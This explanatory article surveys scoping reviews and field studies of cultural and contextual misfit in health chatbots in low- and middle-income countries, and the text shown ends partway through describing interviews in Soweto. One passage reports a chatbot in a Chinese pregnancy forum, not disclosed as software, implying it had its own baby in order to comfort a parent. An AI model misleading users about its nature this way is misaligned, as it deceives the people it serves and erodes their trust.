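# Cultural misalignment in health chatbots in low- and middle-income countries: what scoping reviews and field studies found

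## What cultural misalignment means in a health chatbot

A health chatbot is software that exchanges text or speech with a person about their health. Cultural misalignment is a mismatch between what the chatbot assumes or advises and its users' beliefs, relationships, language and norms. The issue comes up most often in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), where national income per person is below the World Bank's high-income threshold, because developers who offer chatbots there often build them on language models and medical guidance from richer countries. Some authors instead use the terms "majority world" or "Global South" for the regions outside the rich industrial countries, where most people live.

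### Scripted chatbots and language models

Researchers also call chatbots conversational agents or conversational AI. Luxton (2020), in *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health*, lists some of their uses: teaching self-care to people with depression or anxiety, collecting answers to health surveys, planning a patient's discharge from hospital, and telling clinicians about a drug's side effects. The software works in one of two ways, though many services mix them.

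A scripted chatbot sends a question or a menu, matches the reply to one of the options its writers anticipated, and sends the message they wrote for it. A midwife can read every line before launch. If the script includes advice to eat salmon for pregnant women who live far from the sea, all of them will receive it, but a single correction can fix it for everyone.

A large language model (LLM) writes its own replies. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. It can respond to questions nobody foresaw, phrased in the user's own words, but a midwife cannot check its answers in advance. Developers steer it with standing instructions that the user does not see or with documents for it to draw on. Cultural misfit in an LLM is a tendency across many replies, so researchers have to sample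 many of them to find it.

Most people in LMICs use either kind on a mobile phone. SMS works on the cheapest handset without an internet connection, but messages must be short and plain. WhatsApp needs a smartphone and some data, but it carries voice notes, pictures and video, and many people already have it. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 million WhatsApp accounts in Peru, or 60% of the population, and more than 30 million in Argentina. Some households share a phone, so one account may serve several people, and a reply meant for a patient may reach a husband or a mother-in-law first.

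### Too few health workers

The usual argument for health chatbots starts from the lack of staff. *Comparing apples with apples* (Hodgins, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) uses World Health Organization (WHO) data to report 2.9 doctors and 12.9 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people in WHO's Africa region, compared with 36.6 and 83.4 in its Europe region. The ratios are even lower in rural areas. Mental health workers are scarcer: Luxton cites an estimate of as few as 2 per 100,000 people in low-income countries and more than 70 in high-income ones. On its *Key publications* page, WHO projects a worldwide shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million it forecast in 2022. Luxton points out that software is cheap to copy once built, that people can use it at any hour, and that some may find it easier to tell a machine than a person about something shameful.

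WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) estimates that the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs and that 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024. Part of the shortage therefore comes from a lack of money for salaries rather than a lack of trained people, and money for a chatbot may come out of the budget that could have paid a nurse.

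Many governments rely on community health workers, local people with short training who give basic care and advice, often at people's homes. WHO's guidance includes volunteers and people with anything from a few hours to just under two years of training, while the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations describes a paid worker who usually has a year's training or more. Hodgins and colleagues report about 45 different descriptors for the role worldwide. Some projects give the chatbot to these workers instead of to patients. The workers also set a standard for local fit that software has trouble meeting, since a woman who lives in the village already knows which day the clinic opens and whose grandmother will have to agree to a decision.

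### Culture, local context and access

Studies of health chatbots tend to report every kind of poor fit together, and it helps to pull the kinds apart before reading them.

Culture covers family roles, taboos, religion, beliefs about what causes and cures illness, and language, including which words are polite. In *The Typing Cure* (2024), people who had used general-purpose LLM chatbots for mental health support said the recommendations often felt like stereotypically American answers. Some said that prayer would have been a more fitting suggestion. Users may be able to follow such advice even though it doesn't fit their own way of coping.

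Local context is the wider set of conditions that advice has to fit, including clinics, prices, the medicines in pharmacies, the food in markets, transport and safety. Strictly speaking, culture is one of these conditions, and many authors use "local context" to mean all of them. The material conditions still deserve separate discussion, because respecting a family's customs does not make insulin available where the pharmacy has none.

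Access is whether a person can reach the chatbot and keep using it. That takes a phone, electricity to charge it, money for data, usually some ability to read, and a safe place to take the phone out. Crime can therefore fall under two headings. Phone theft is an access problem because it cuts people off from the chatbot, but theft that empties a pharmacy makes the chatbot's advice impractical.

Peters and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which someone with asthma asks a chatbot for help, and it recommends an electronic air filter. The person lives in a house with no glass in the windows, where the power regularly fails. The imagined user responds, "what do you know about living in Cuba, chatbot? Clearly nothing!"

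The most obvious fault is that the advice ignores local context. An air filter works by repeatedly cleaning the air in a closed room, but with the windows open, air from the street comes in as fast as the machine can clean it. The filter also stops during power cuts and may cost more than the household can afford. Advice that fit the house could deal with stove smoke, bedding, or where to get an inhaler and how to use it.

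Even if a developer fixed that and the chatbot recommended moving the stove outside, the advice could still fail for cultural reasons. The person asking may be a daughter-in-law with no say over the kitchen. The older people in the house may blame asthma on cold drinks or night air and see no point in moving the stove. The reply may be in stiff textbook Spanish that nobody uses in everyday conversation. These problems are unrelated to windows or electricity, and a developer would learn of them only by talking to families.

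Lack of access could have prevented the conversation altogether. The power cut that stops the filter also leaves the phone uncharged and may take down the mobile network. Someone who has run out of data never receives the advice and so never complains about it, which means the chatbot's logs will include the irritated asthma patient but not the neighbour who could not get online.

Peters and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their example. They argue that culture is so entangled with prices, transport and climate that a strict definition of it loses its meaning in practice, and that users will find a chatbot appropriate only if it fits all of these at once. Naderbagi, Loblay and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation of Digital Health Interventions*, a review of 16 health apps and websites that developers had adapted for particular groups, likewise conclude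 that adaptation should link culture to economic conditions and social systems. This is surely right about what the user experiences, since the man in Cuba does not care whether the chatbot's failure was cultural or practical.

A definition that combines cultural and material barriers is less helpful for repairing a chatbot or judging a study of it, because the two kinds of barrier need different remedies. More training text in Cuban Spanish will not put glass in a window, and a free data bundle will not persuade a grandmother. Braithwaite and Resnicow, in *Ethnicity and Health*, observe that researchers who compare ethnic groups without accounting for income may attribute differences caused by income to ethnicity, and so send research and service funds to the wrong place. The same can happen with chatbots. If half the "cultural barriers" in a study are really the price of data, a culturally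 adapted chatbot will disappoint, and people will wrongly blame the adaptation.

### Surface and deep adaptation

Developers can adapt a health programme to a culture at a surface or a deep level. The usual terms come from Kenneth Resnicow and colleagues, who set them out for public health campaigns in the United States in *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (1999). Surface adaptation matches the materials to observable features of the audience, such as its language, food, music, clothing and familiar places. Deep adaptation takes account of the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that shape the health behaviour in question. In Resnicow's account, surface adaptation makes people receptive to a message, and deep adaptation makes it matter to them.

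In the asthma case, surface adaptation would add Cuban Spanish and a picture of a Havana street, but the chatbot might still recommend the filter. Deep adaptation would start with how families there explain breathlessness, who looks after the sick person, and what the household can afford. Resnicow's deep level includes both money and family, so "deep" refers to how thoroughly the chatbot is adapted, whether the problem came from custom or from economic conditions.

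In practice, projects often make mostly surface changes. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* reports that the changes made when moving a set of videos from one country to another were almost entirely of this kind, reflecting local food, climate and communities. The team writes that it would ideally also have reworked the videos around local family structures, gender roles and economic realities. Two cases in the review by Naderbagi and colleagues went deeper. In India, the developers of an app about high blood pressure recognised that people there make health decisions together, and added an animation of a person discussing the condition with family and friends in a village. Focus groups advised presenting a mental health programme called Step-by-Step to young adults in China as a tool for stress or academic performance, because the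 stigma of mental illness would keep people away from anything labelled as treatment.

A chatbot is also misaligned if it takes cultural adaptation too far, for example by offering every Peruvian a herbal remedy. Braithwaite and Resnicow use the phrase "ethnic glossing" for treating a group as though all its members thought alike, and they note that even young people in one American public housing complex will differ widely in religion, schooling and politics.

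It is uncertain how useful the distinction between surface and deep structure is. Braithwaite and Resnicow assert that deep structure "determines program impact", but they also admit that this had hardly been tested, and they cite a study in which Black American smokers who got a culturally adapted video had quit at about the same rate after six months as those who got a standard one. A later review of guidance on moving health programmes to new settings, *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, judged the distinction rather theoretical because no guidance document gave a method for sorting changes into one type or the other. The distinction is useful for asking what a team left unchanged, but it does not provide a measurement.

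### Why a language model may misfit

The cause of a cultural misfit is usually easy to trace in a scripted chatbot, because somebody wrote the message with a different reader in mind, but in an LLM chatbot the foreign assumption can enter at several points.

Cultural misalignment can start with the training text. A model learns which continuations are common, so the circumstances that appear most often in its training text become its defaults. If most of the asthma advice in that text came from people with closed windows and steady electricity, the model will present air filters as ordinary advice. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study by a volunteer research collective called the Data Provenance Initiative, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets back to their makers. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted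 for less than 0.2% of the material in each medium, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) for text and in hours for speech and video. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of the text. More countries appear in the data every year, but the concentration has not eased significantly since 2013.

The 0.2% figure is good evidence about who assembles post-training data, the examples from which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions, at least for public datasets up to 2024. Longpre and colleagues assigned each dataset to the country where the organisation that released it has its headquarters, so a collection of Quechua stories published by a university in Boston would count as North American. They did not audit the far larger mass of web pages that a model learns from first, so Peters and colleagues go further than the audit does when they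 cite the figure as evidence about that stage. Latin Americans write a good deal of the web's Spanish and Portuguese, and their share of that text is likely to be higher than 0.2%.

It matters who wrote the training text, as well as how much of it there is. Peters and colleagues point out that the available text about an under-represented group is often not written by its members. For example, the phrase "Black women" may appear in training data more often in outsiders' descriptions than in Black women's writing about themselves, so a model told to answer as a Black woman will tend to reproduce the outsiders' picture. In health, the equivalent would be a model that learned about Andean healers mainly from travel writing and anthropology. It could describe a ritual correctly but have little idea what a patient in Huancayo expects from it, or whether she would mention it to her doctor.

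After the first training, developers commonly show people pairs of answers to the same question and adjust the model to favour the answers they prefer. If few of those people have lived with power cuts, few will mark down an answer that recommends an electric air filter.

Medical guidance carries its own assumptions, even in scripted chatbots. A clinical guideline is written for a particular health system, with its laboratories, affordable drugs and common diseases. For example, ibuprofen is ordinary advice for fever and aching limbs where dengue is rare, but where dengue is common, doctors tell people to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin until they have ruled the disease out, because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding. A chatbot that recommended ibuprofen there without this warning would be dangerous in any language, because its advice would be wrong for the local diseases, not the local culture.

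Finally, misalignment can enter through the conversation itself. People rarely explain their circumstances to a chatbot. Someone who types that their asthma is worse at night will not think to add that the windows have no glass, so the model relies on its default assumptions. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models seldom adjusted their health answers even when earlier messages contained cultural cues.

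Teaching a model the local language is the most popular remedy, but it may leave most cultural misalignment in place. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones on survey questions about values and on everyday customs. The Indian models came no closer than the global ones to the answers Indians give. The researchers attribute this to a scarcity of text rooted in Indian life, especially in the first stage of training. That explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated, and the questions were not about health.

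### What each kind of study can answer

Different kinds of study reveal different aspects of cultural misalignment. A scoping review systematically searches and maps existing research, usually without pooling the results into one estimate, and can show which countries and problems nobody has studied. Interviews and workshops reveal mismatches that a developer would not have guessed, but not how common they are. Reports of co-design, in which developers work with the intended users starting with the choice of problem, record what a team changed and why. Usage records measure effective access, meaning whether people stay with a programme long enough to receive more than a nominal part of it. Tests of models score answers to set questions, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), with no patient involved. Showing whether a chatbot improved anyone's health requires a trial that compares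 people who got it with similar people who did not.

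## What scoping reviews report about AI, chatbots and local context

Peters and colleagues' study of Latin America cites a scoping review as evidence that AI health tools in LMICs often respond poorly to local contexts. That review, *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* (Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues, 2022), covers medical AI of every kind, and only two of its ten studies concern chatbots. The three tools it faults for poor fit with local context are a cancer treatment adviser, a tuberculosis X-ray reader and a diagnostic aid for rural doctors. Reviews that focus on chatbots contain little about culture, largely because few of the studies they collected took place in LMICs.

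### Ten studies from 1,104 records

Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues reviewed what happened when clinics and patients in LMICs used AI. They searched five databases and Google Scholar for work from January 2009 to September 2021 and found 1,104 records after removing duplicates. Three of them screened the titles and abstracts, then read the promising papers in full. They kept only peer-reviewed papers in English that evaluated a tool in real use, which left ten. The requirement for real use ruled out many papers showing that a model could work but had not yet been used in a clinic.

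Four of the ten studies came from China and one each from Ecuador, India, Malawi, Mexico, Peru and South Africa. Eight were in upper-middle-income countries, and Malawi was the only low-income country. Nine were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers collected data at one point in time. The tenth was a randomised trial in Malawi among 1,462 adults with symptoms of tuberculosis. Patients started treatment sooner when software read their chest X-rays than they did with usual care, but each extra year of life in good health cost about $4,620, more than the health system there would be willing to pay.

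The review's search ended 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its evidence on chatbots comes from an earlier generation of software, before LLM chatbots became widely available.

### Watson for Oncology, Brilliant Doctor and the Peruvian tuberculosis app

The reviewers recorded each tool's strengths and weaknesses on nine points, including agreement with doctors, ease of use, cost-effectiveness and whether the tool took account of local context. On local context, they marked a weakness for three tools and a strength for none. They gave the other seven a dash, which meant the original paper had too little information or the point did not apply.

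IBM's Watson for Oncology suggests treatments for cancer. A doctor enters a patient's details, and the software lists treatments it recommends and others worth considering. Researchers at a Chinese university hospital checked whether the treatments 362 past patients had received were in either group. Agreement ranged from 12% for one type of cancer to 96% for another. In some of the mismatches, Watson's choice was too expensive or unavailable. In others, the doctors considered it too aggressive or too inconvenient for the patient, or preferred a locally available alternative. The researchers suspected the cause was Watson's training in the United States on American medical literature.

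Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of quality, because either the doctor or the software may be wrong when they disagree. A hospital that still uses outdated treatments would also produce a low score. But a drug that the patient cannot buy is a poor recommendation, however strong the trial evidence for it.

Brilliant Doctor, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors during consultations. In a study of 22 clinicians in rural Chinese clinics, the clinicians found the suggestions generally good and liked having a quick way to look things up. But the system prompted them for more information than they had time to enter, and it missed laboratory results because it had no link to the clinics' other computer systems. It also lacked information on patients' income and insurance, which determine what treatment they can have. The researchers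 thought it would have been more useful for triage (sorting patients by urgency) than as a doctor's assistant.

Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues attribute the Baidu tool's poor fit to training data from outside the setting where clinicians used it, which left it poorly informed about local diseases and available treatments. Baidu and the village clinics are both Chinese, so a clash of national cultures can hardly explain the problem. The review gives the same explanation for Watson's poor fit, training data from elsewhere.

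In Peru, nurses uploaded images of chest X-rays to an app that looked for signs of tuberculosis. The seven nurses and five doctors who took part reported crashes and mistranslations. The clinics had weaker internet connections and fewer X-ray viewers than the project team had expected, and the staff were less used to mobile technology.

Most of these faults concern material local context (prices, drug supply, insurance, clinic equipment), and the poor connections in Peru are a matter of access. The mistranslations and the Chinese doctors' view that a treatment was too aggressive might count as cultural. The review gives no examples of the mistranslations, so they may have been minor or serious. The doctors may have had in mind what patients and families in China expect, or simply how frail a particular patient was. The reviewers describe no clash with family roles, religion or beliefs about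 illness in any of the three cases.

### How the finding came to be applied to chatbots

None of the three tools is a chatbot. Watson and Brilliant Doctor advise doctors, and the tuberculosis app analyses an image. The reviewers group all three with tools that support physicians and put the two chatbots in a separate group of assistants for patients. Both chatbots have a dash under local context.

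This is easy to miss in the abstract. One sentence lists the applications the reviewers found, ending with health chatbots, and two sentences later another lists the challenges, ending with a "lack of adeptness with local contexts". Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, the preprint of their Latin American study. They wrote that the review had found chatbots among the AI applications in use in LMICs, and that this lack of adeptness was among the most common challenges for "these interventions". In the 2026 article, Peters and colleagues replaced the quotation with a paraphrase and kept the rest. The article's reference list confirms that the source is the review by Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues. Two sentences after citing the review, the article cites a co-design study with families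 in Soweto, South Africa, which did not evaluate a chatbot either.

If "these interventions" means AI tools in general, the sentence is a fair summary, although "most common" is a strong term for a weakness recorded in three of ten studies. But the article is about chatbots, so many readers will think the sentence is too. Anyone who cites it as evidence that chatbots fail to fit local contexts will be relying on studies of a cancer adviser, an X-ray reader and a consultation aid.

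Chatbots may still have the same fault. Watson went wrong because its makers trained it on the medical literature of a rich country, and LLMs are trained on much the same literature. Like Brilliant Doctor, they have no information about a patient's income or insurance. A doctor can discard an impractical suggestion, while a patient may not find out that it is impractical until she reaches the pharmacy. But she can tell a chatbot that she can't afford the drug and ask for something else, which the doctors in the Watson study had no equivalent way to do. Studies of chatbots would need to measure how often either happens. Peters and colleagues' argument does not depend on this citation, since their own workshops supply the main evidence.

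### What the two chatbot studies reported

Both chatbots in the 2022 review were Chinese. One, called Doctor Bot, lets people describe their symptoms and suggests what the illness might be. Researchers analysed 47,684 consultations by 16,519 mostly young users, along with their feedback. Most of the feedback was positive, but some users complained that the information was insufficient, overwhelming or difficult to understand, and some thought the diagnosis was wrong.

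These complaints don't reveal much about culture. A user might find a reply difficult because it uses medical jargon, because it explains illness in terms nobody in the family uses, or because it is long and the screen is small. Each problem would need a different fix, and users seldom specify which one they had in brief comments at the end of a session. One person may even find a message "insufficient" that another finds "overwhelming."

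The other chatbot replied to members seeking support in YouBaoBao, an online pregnancy community. The study covered 3,445 users. The chatbot shortened the wait for an answer and drew positive responses about as well as human members did. The researchers had not told members that it was software. In one exchange, it comforted a new parent by implying that it had been through the same thing with its own baby.

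Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues discuss the incident under trust, which seems right. The reply was dishonest, but it fit the culture. A parent in that forum might well have written it, which is probably why it was comforting. A chatbot can follow a community's customs closely and still do something its users would object to if they knew.

### Reviews devoted to chatbots

Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Agents in Health Care*, mapped research on health chatbots worldwide. They screened 11,233 records from an April 2019 search and included 47 reports, two of them on trials still under way. Forty reports came from high-income countries, six from middle-income countries and none from low-income countries.

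The six chatbots were an adviser on children's generic medicines in the Philippines, a companion for stressed teenagers in China, a program in Pakistan that tried to diagnose autism and fear of the dark, a diabetes programme and a spoken health adviser in India, and an HIV counselling chatbot in South Africa. The review also includes 11 randomised trials, all from high-income countries or Hong Kong. In April 2019, then, the literature contained some evidence that chatbots could help people with problems such as depression, but no randomised evidence from an LMIC.

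The reviewers treated culture as an aspect of a chatbot's personality. They gave each chatbot labels such as "coach like", "informal" or "health care professional like". The label "culture specific" meant that a chatbot spoke the native language or had a native name. Three chatbots received it, two from Switzerland and one from France. In Resnicow's terms this is surface adaptation. The reviewers recorded nothing deeper, so the review cannot show whether any developer attempted it. The HIV chatbot in South Africa was criticized for being too formal. The reviewers treated formality as a personality trait, but how formally to address someone about a stigmatized disease also depends on local manners.

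Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, carried out a systematic review, which goes further than a scoping review by judging how far each study can be trusted. They screened 1,961 articles on chatbots that help people exercise, eat better, stop smoking, take their medicine or cut down on drugs, and kept 15. Their text places the 13 studies that gave a location in "low-income countries". This must be a mistake for high-income, because the countries they name are the United States, Australia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Their table of studies gives a location for 14, all in high-income countries.

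The slip matters because the review concludes that AI chatbots have shown efficacy "among large and diverse populations". A reader who has seen the phrase "low-income countries" might assume that these populations included people there. The samples were also mostly smaller than "large" suggests. The median is 116 people, and the average is about 7,200 only because one study covered 99,217 Americans enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Only four of the 15 studies were randomised trials, and nine compared people before and after using a chatbot with no control group. The reviewers call for stronger trials before anyone draws firm conclusions.

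*Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, a later scoping review by Anisha, Sen and Bain (2024), covers 43 studies from January 2010 to July 2023 on chatbots and digital avatars for chronic illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. They give the heavy toll of these diseases in LMICs as one reason for the review. They found inadequate evidence that the software helps people manage their illness, and a shortage of agents that are personalised, empathetic and "contextually aware".

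The last phrase resembles the wording of the 2022 review but means something different. Anisha and colleagues are concerned with emotional and social interaction, such as whether the software responds suitably to a worried patient. An agent could do this very well and still recommend a drug that no nearby pharmacy sells. Combining statements from several reviews that health AI "lacks context" may therefore group together quite different complaints.

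### Health chatbots in Africa

Phiri and Munoriyarwa (2023), in *Health Chatbots in Africa*, come closest to the subject of cultural misalignment. They searched for literature from January 2017 to July 2022, screened 212 records and included 12. Six of the 12 cover only South Africa, one covers Kenya, one Nigeria, one both Kenya and Nigeria, one Tunisia and Nigeria, and two the whole continent. Only four of the articles describe specific chatbots and how their makers developed them, and three are reviews, so the number of African chatbots with any published evaluation was smaller than 12.

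Language gets more attention than any other cultural theme. Africa has roughly a third of the world's languages, but the reviewers found few chatbots that use them. One exception answers questions about pregnancy and new babies in isiXhosa, a South African language. Another, tested in Tunisia, answered in English, French, Arabic, Tunisian, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, and its users were satisfied. The makers of Likita, a proposed medical chatbot, had not yet tested it. In Kenya, the team behind Zuri, which supports women with depression around childbirth, added Swahili after its first evaluation.

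The reviewers discuss language as a form of accessibility, alongside data costs, power supply and smartphone ownership. That makes sense for people who can't read English at all, since they can't use an English chatbot. It fits bilingual users less well, because they can read the English reply but may find it cold or foreign. Users of the HIV chatbot in South Africa evidently had access, and they said that talking to it felt natural and that they appreciated the privacy. Yet some had concerns about the language it used, the unnatural speed of its replies and its failure to understand some questions.

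The review also gives a cultural reason to offer chatbots. Young people may find it difficult to discuss sex, contraception or HIV with older adults, and a chatbot lets them ask questions without having to. Phiri and Munoriyarwa see this as an opportunity because Africa's population is so young. Privacy concerns could undo this advantage. In a South African study, female sex workers with HIV worried that using a chatbot might disclose where they worked or expose them to other people.

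The review concluded that the data were insufficient to show whether chatbots were supporting health effectively in the region. Much of the research was about HIV, COVID-19 or maternal care, and very little came from rural areas, where most Africans live. The method also had weaknesses. A single researcher did the screening, and the search required the word "Africa", so it could have missed an article that named only Ghana or Senegal. The reviewers repeated the search in PubMed with the names of all 54 countries and found nothing more, which is reassuring about medical journals but less so about conference papers and project reports.

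### Communities consulted too little and too late

Much of the digital health work in LMICs concerns mothers and babies. One review in this area offers substantial evidence about culture, but it barely covers chatbots. *Digital Health Technologies for Maternal and Child Health in Africa* (Till, Mkhize and colleagues, 2023) draws on 141 articles from public health, social science and human-computer interaction, and on interviews with 28 specialists, including researchers and NGO staff. Of the 92 articles that included a digital tool, 42 used a purpose-built mobile app and 29 used text messages. The rest used websites, social media, wearable sensors, videos or voice messages. The review has no separate category for chatbots, but it mentions some that share advice on breastfeeding.

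The central question was who took part in the design, and when. Some projects worked with the community from the beginning, but many relied on experts or brought in local people only to test a finished product. One public health researcher told the interviewers that communities had evaluated interventions they had not helped design. At least one project failed because its designers had not considered how many people owned a phone or what text messages cost. Talking to users early would probably have prevented this.

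The reviewers also found that mothers appear in 80 articles, community health workers in 28, single parents in 16, fathers in 13 and grandparents in four. Many projects assumed a nuclear family in places where families were larger and other relatives had a say in raising children. Two research teams reported that leaving out grandmothers had harmed their work, and both now recommend including them. A specialist in human-computer interaction said that even fathers who tried to take part felt they did not belong, because nearly all the material was for mothers.

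This is a deep misfit in Resnicow's sense, and translation would not fix it. A message about exclusive breastfeeding can be in perfect isiZulu and still reach only the mother, when her own mother or mother-in-law is the one who thinks the baby needs porridge. A chatbot that talks privately with one person has the same limitation. The breastfeeding programmes that Till and colleagues describe as very successful worked through community health workers, older relatives, local celebrities and government initiatives as well as phones.

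The reviewers' selection rules make the evidence stronger than its small connection to chatbots might suggest. They required articles to have a community focus and a co-design approach. If communities were involved late even in these projects, they were presumably involved no earlier in projects that never aimed to involve them. However, the reviewers cannot have applied the rules very strictly, since they included expert-led projects. Part of the problem is the term "co-design" itself. At least one specialist in each of the three disciplines made no distinction between co-design and community engagement in general, so an article that uses the term may mean a year of joint work or one afternoon's focus group. The review also shares a limitation with the literature it criticises, because COVID-19 restrictions meant that the reviewers interviewed specialists but no community members.

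### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews have not filled the gap. Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?*, examined 24 studies from 2022 to 2025, the first years of widely available LLMs. They grouped the findings under four themes, none of which is culture: interoperability, meaning whether health records from different systems can work together well enough to train accurate models; economic and infrastructure hurdles in poor countries; the difficulty companies in emerging economies have in forming partnerships with global AI firms; and the need for regulation and international monitoring.

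They conclude that developers need to recalibrate tools trained on data from high-income countries before using them in the Global South. For software that predicts risk, a team can compare the predicted rate of a disease with the actual rate among local patients, then adjust the predictions until the two match. There is no equivalent procedure for a chatbot, because its output is text. Before anyone can adapt its answers to a place, somebody has to decide what a good answer there would be, which involves clinics, prices and families as well as statistics.

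*Utilising artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems* (Mallon, Lippert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on AI in ambulance services and other care before a patient reaches hospital. It screened 2,648 records and included 16 studies. Nine were from China, no other country had more than one, and none was from a low-income country. The tools forecast demand for ambulances, sorted emergency calls or predicted conditions such as stroke, and none was a chatbot. The review concludes that developers must give proper consideration to local sociocultural contexts. This advice is sensible, but it can't have come from observing cultural problems, because 15 of the 16 studies used existing records and so did not test how patients or families responded to the software's advice.

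*Large language models and global health equity* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses chatbots built on LLMs, but it is a viewpoint article rather than a scoping review. Chen, Zeng and colleagues note that medical LLMs are still developed and used mostly in high-income countries, so the technology could widen the health gaps it was supposed to narrow. They see hope in newer models that are cheaper or that anyone can download and modify, and they propose a plan organised around people, products, platforms, processes and policies. A local team that can modify a model does not need a foreign company's permission to adapt it to the local culture, but it still needs local material and local people to judge the answers.

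*Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (2026) returns to the broad approach of the 2022 review. It covers how health services use AI, not how engineers build it, and focuses on barriers to introducing AI, strategies that help, ethics, and whether projects can last. Because the review covers medical AI as a whole, what chatbots say to patients is at most a small part of it.

The main reviews compare as follows.

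| Review | Scope | Studies | Countries | Chatbots | What the reviewers say of culture or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tudor Car and colleagues | Health chatbots worldwide, to April 2019 | 47 reports | 40 high-income, 6 middle-income, no low-income | All | "Culture specific" means native language or names; three European chatbots |
| Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues | All medical AI in real use in LMICs, 2009–2021 | 10 | 4 from China; 8 from upper-middle-income countries | 2 | Poor local fit in three tools, none a chatbot |
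| Aggarwal and colleagues | AI chatbots for changing health behaviour, to June 2022 | 15 | All known locations high-income | All | Not among the outcomes they extracted |
| Phiri and Munoriyarwa | Health chatbots in Africa, 2017–2022 | 12 | 6 on South Africa alone | All, though some articles are themselves reviews | Too few African languages; trust and privacy matter |
| Till and colleagues | Digital maternal and child health in LMICs | 141 | Mainly sub-Saharan Africa as a focus | No separate category | Communities involved late; fathers and grandparents left out |
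| Anisha and colleagues | AI agents for chronic illness, 2010–2023 | 43 | Worldwide search | All, including avatars | Too little awareness of emotional and social context |
| Hussain and colleagues | Health AI in the Global South, 2022–2025 | 24 | Global South | Not one of the four themes | Tools from rich countries need recalibration |
| Mallon and colleagues | AI in emergency care before hospital in LMICs, 2014–2024 | 16 | 9 from China, no low-income | 0 | Advice to consider sociocultural context |

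### What a count of studies cannot show

Scoping reviews are good at finding gaps in research. Tudor Car and colleagues searched several databases by a published method and found no chatbot study from a low-income country, which is better evidence of a gap than one researcher's impression. The gap may still be smaller than it looks. Five of the eight reviews in the table accepted only papers in English, a serious restriction in a field where so much of the work is Chinese. Pilot projects run by a ministry or a charity also often end in an internal report that no database lists.

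Scoping reviews can't establish how common a problem is. The 2022 review, for example, can't support a conclusion that 30% of medical AI tools in LMICs fit their surroundings badly, because its table has only a dash under local context for seven tools, and a dash may mean that nobody looked. One of the seven is an AI-assisted scan for COVID-19 in Ecuador, which hospital staff kept using for triage even after more accurate laboratory tests became available, because it was faster. The table lists the scan as improving the hospital's workflow and suiting its existing infrastructure. Other tools with a dash could fit their local context very badly.

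Even if every cell were filled in, the figure would describe published studies, not the people who use the tools. The Peruvian study, with 12 health workers, counts as much as the study of Doctor Bot, with 16,519 users. Adding reviews together can also count the same study more than once. The South African HIV chatbot appears in both Tudor Car and colleagues and Phiri and Munoriyarwa, described as overly formal in one and pleasantly natural in the other, so a reader could mistake it for two chatbots with opposite results.

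The causes of poor local fit are even harder to establish. The usual explanation is training on data from elsewhere, and Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues found signs of this in Watson, Brilliant Doctor and a Mexican program that helps health workers without radiology training assess breast lumps by ultrasound. The Mexican program agreed perfectly with a radiologist, though on only 32 lumps. Watson's training had a single origin, yet it agreed with Chinese doctors 96% of the time for one cancer and 12% for another. Foreign training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the task probably matters too. A lump looks much the same on a scan in any country, but the best treatment for a patient depends on what the hospital stocks and who pays.

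This is a reasonable guess, but a scoping review can only suggest it. To test it for Watson, researchers would have to compare how often Watson agrees with doctors in American and Chinese hospitals treating similar patients. To test whether cultural misfit makes a chatbot less effective, they would have to randomly assign people to a version adapted to its users or one that isn't. Meta-analyses of cultural adaptation, which pool the results of many trials, come closer to answering that question than any scoping review.

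## Cost, access and crime: interviews in Soweto

*Must you make an app?* (Klingberg, Motlhatlhedi and colleagues, 2022), which Peters and colleagues cite, reports interviews with 28 women in Soweto, a Johannesburg township of about 1.3 million people. Over two weeks in May 2021, before starting any design work with residents, the researchers asked the women about raising children, using clinics and getting health information. They asked about digital health in general and did not test a chatbot, but the women described obstacles that would interrupt a chatbot conversation as well as stop an app from loading.

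### The interviews and their analysis

Ten of the women had recently had a baby. Ten were relatives or others who helped look after the children in those households, such as grandmothers, aunts and sisters, and eight were community health workers. All 28 were Black African. The mothers were taking part in a health trial that the research unit was already running, and the community health workers worked on it. Each woman received R156 (about $10 at the time) to cover travel and other costs.

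The interviews took place in private rooms on a hospital campus, in English, isiZulu or Setswana. Two of the three interviewers already worked with the community health workers, so the third, Klingberg, did seven of the eight interviews with that group.

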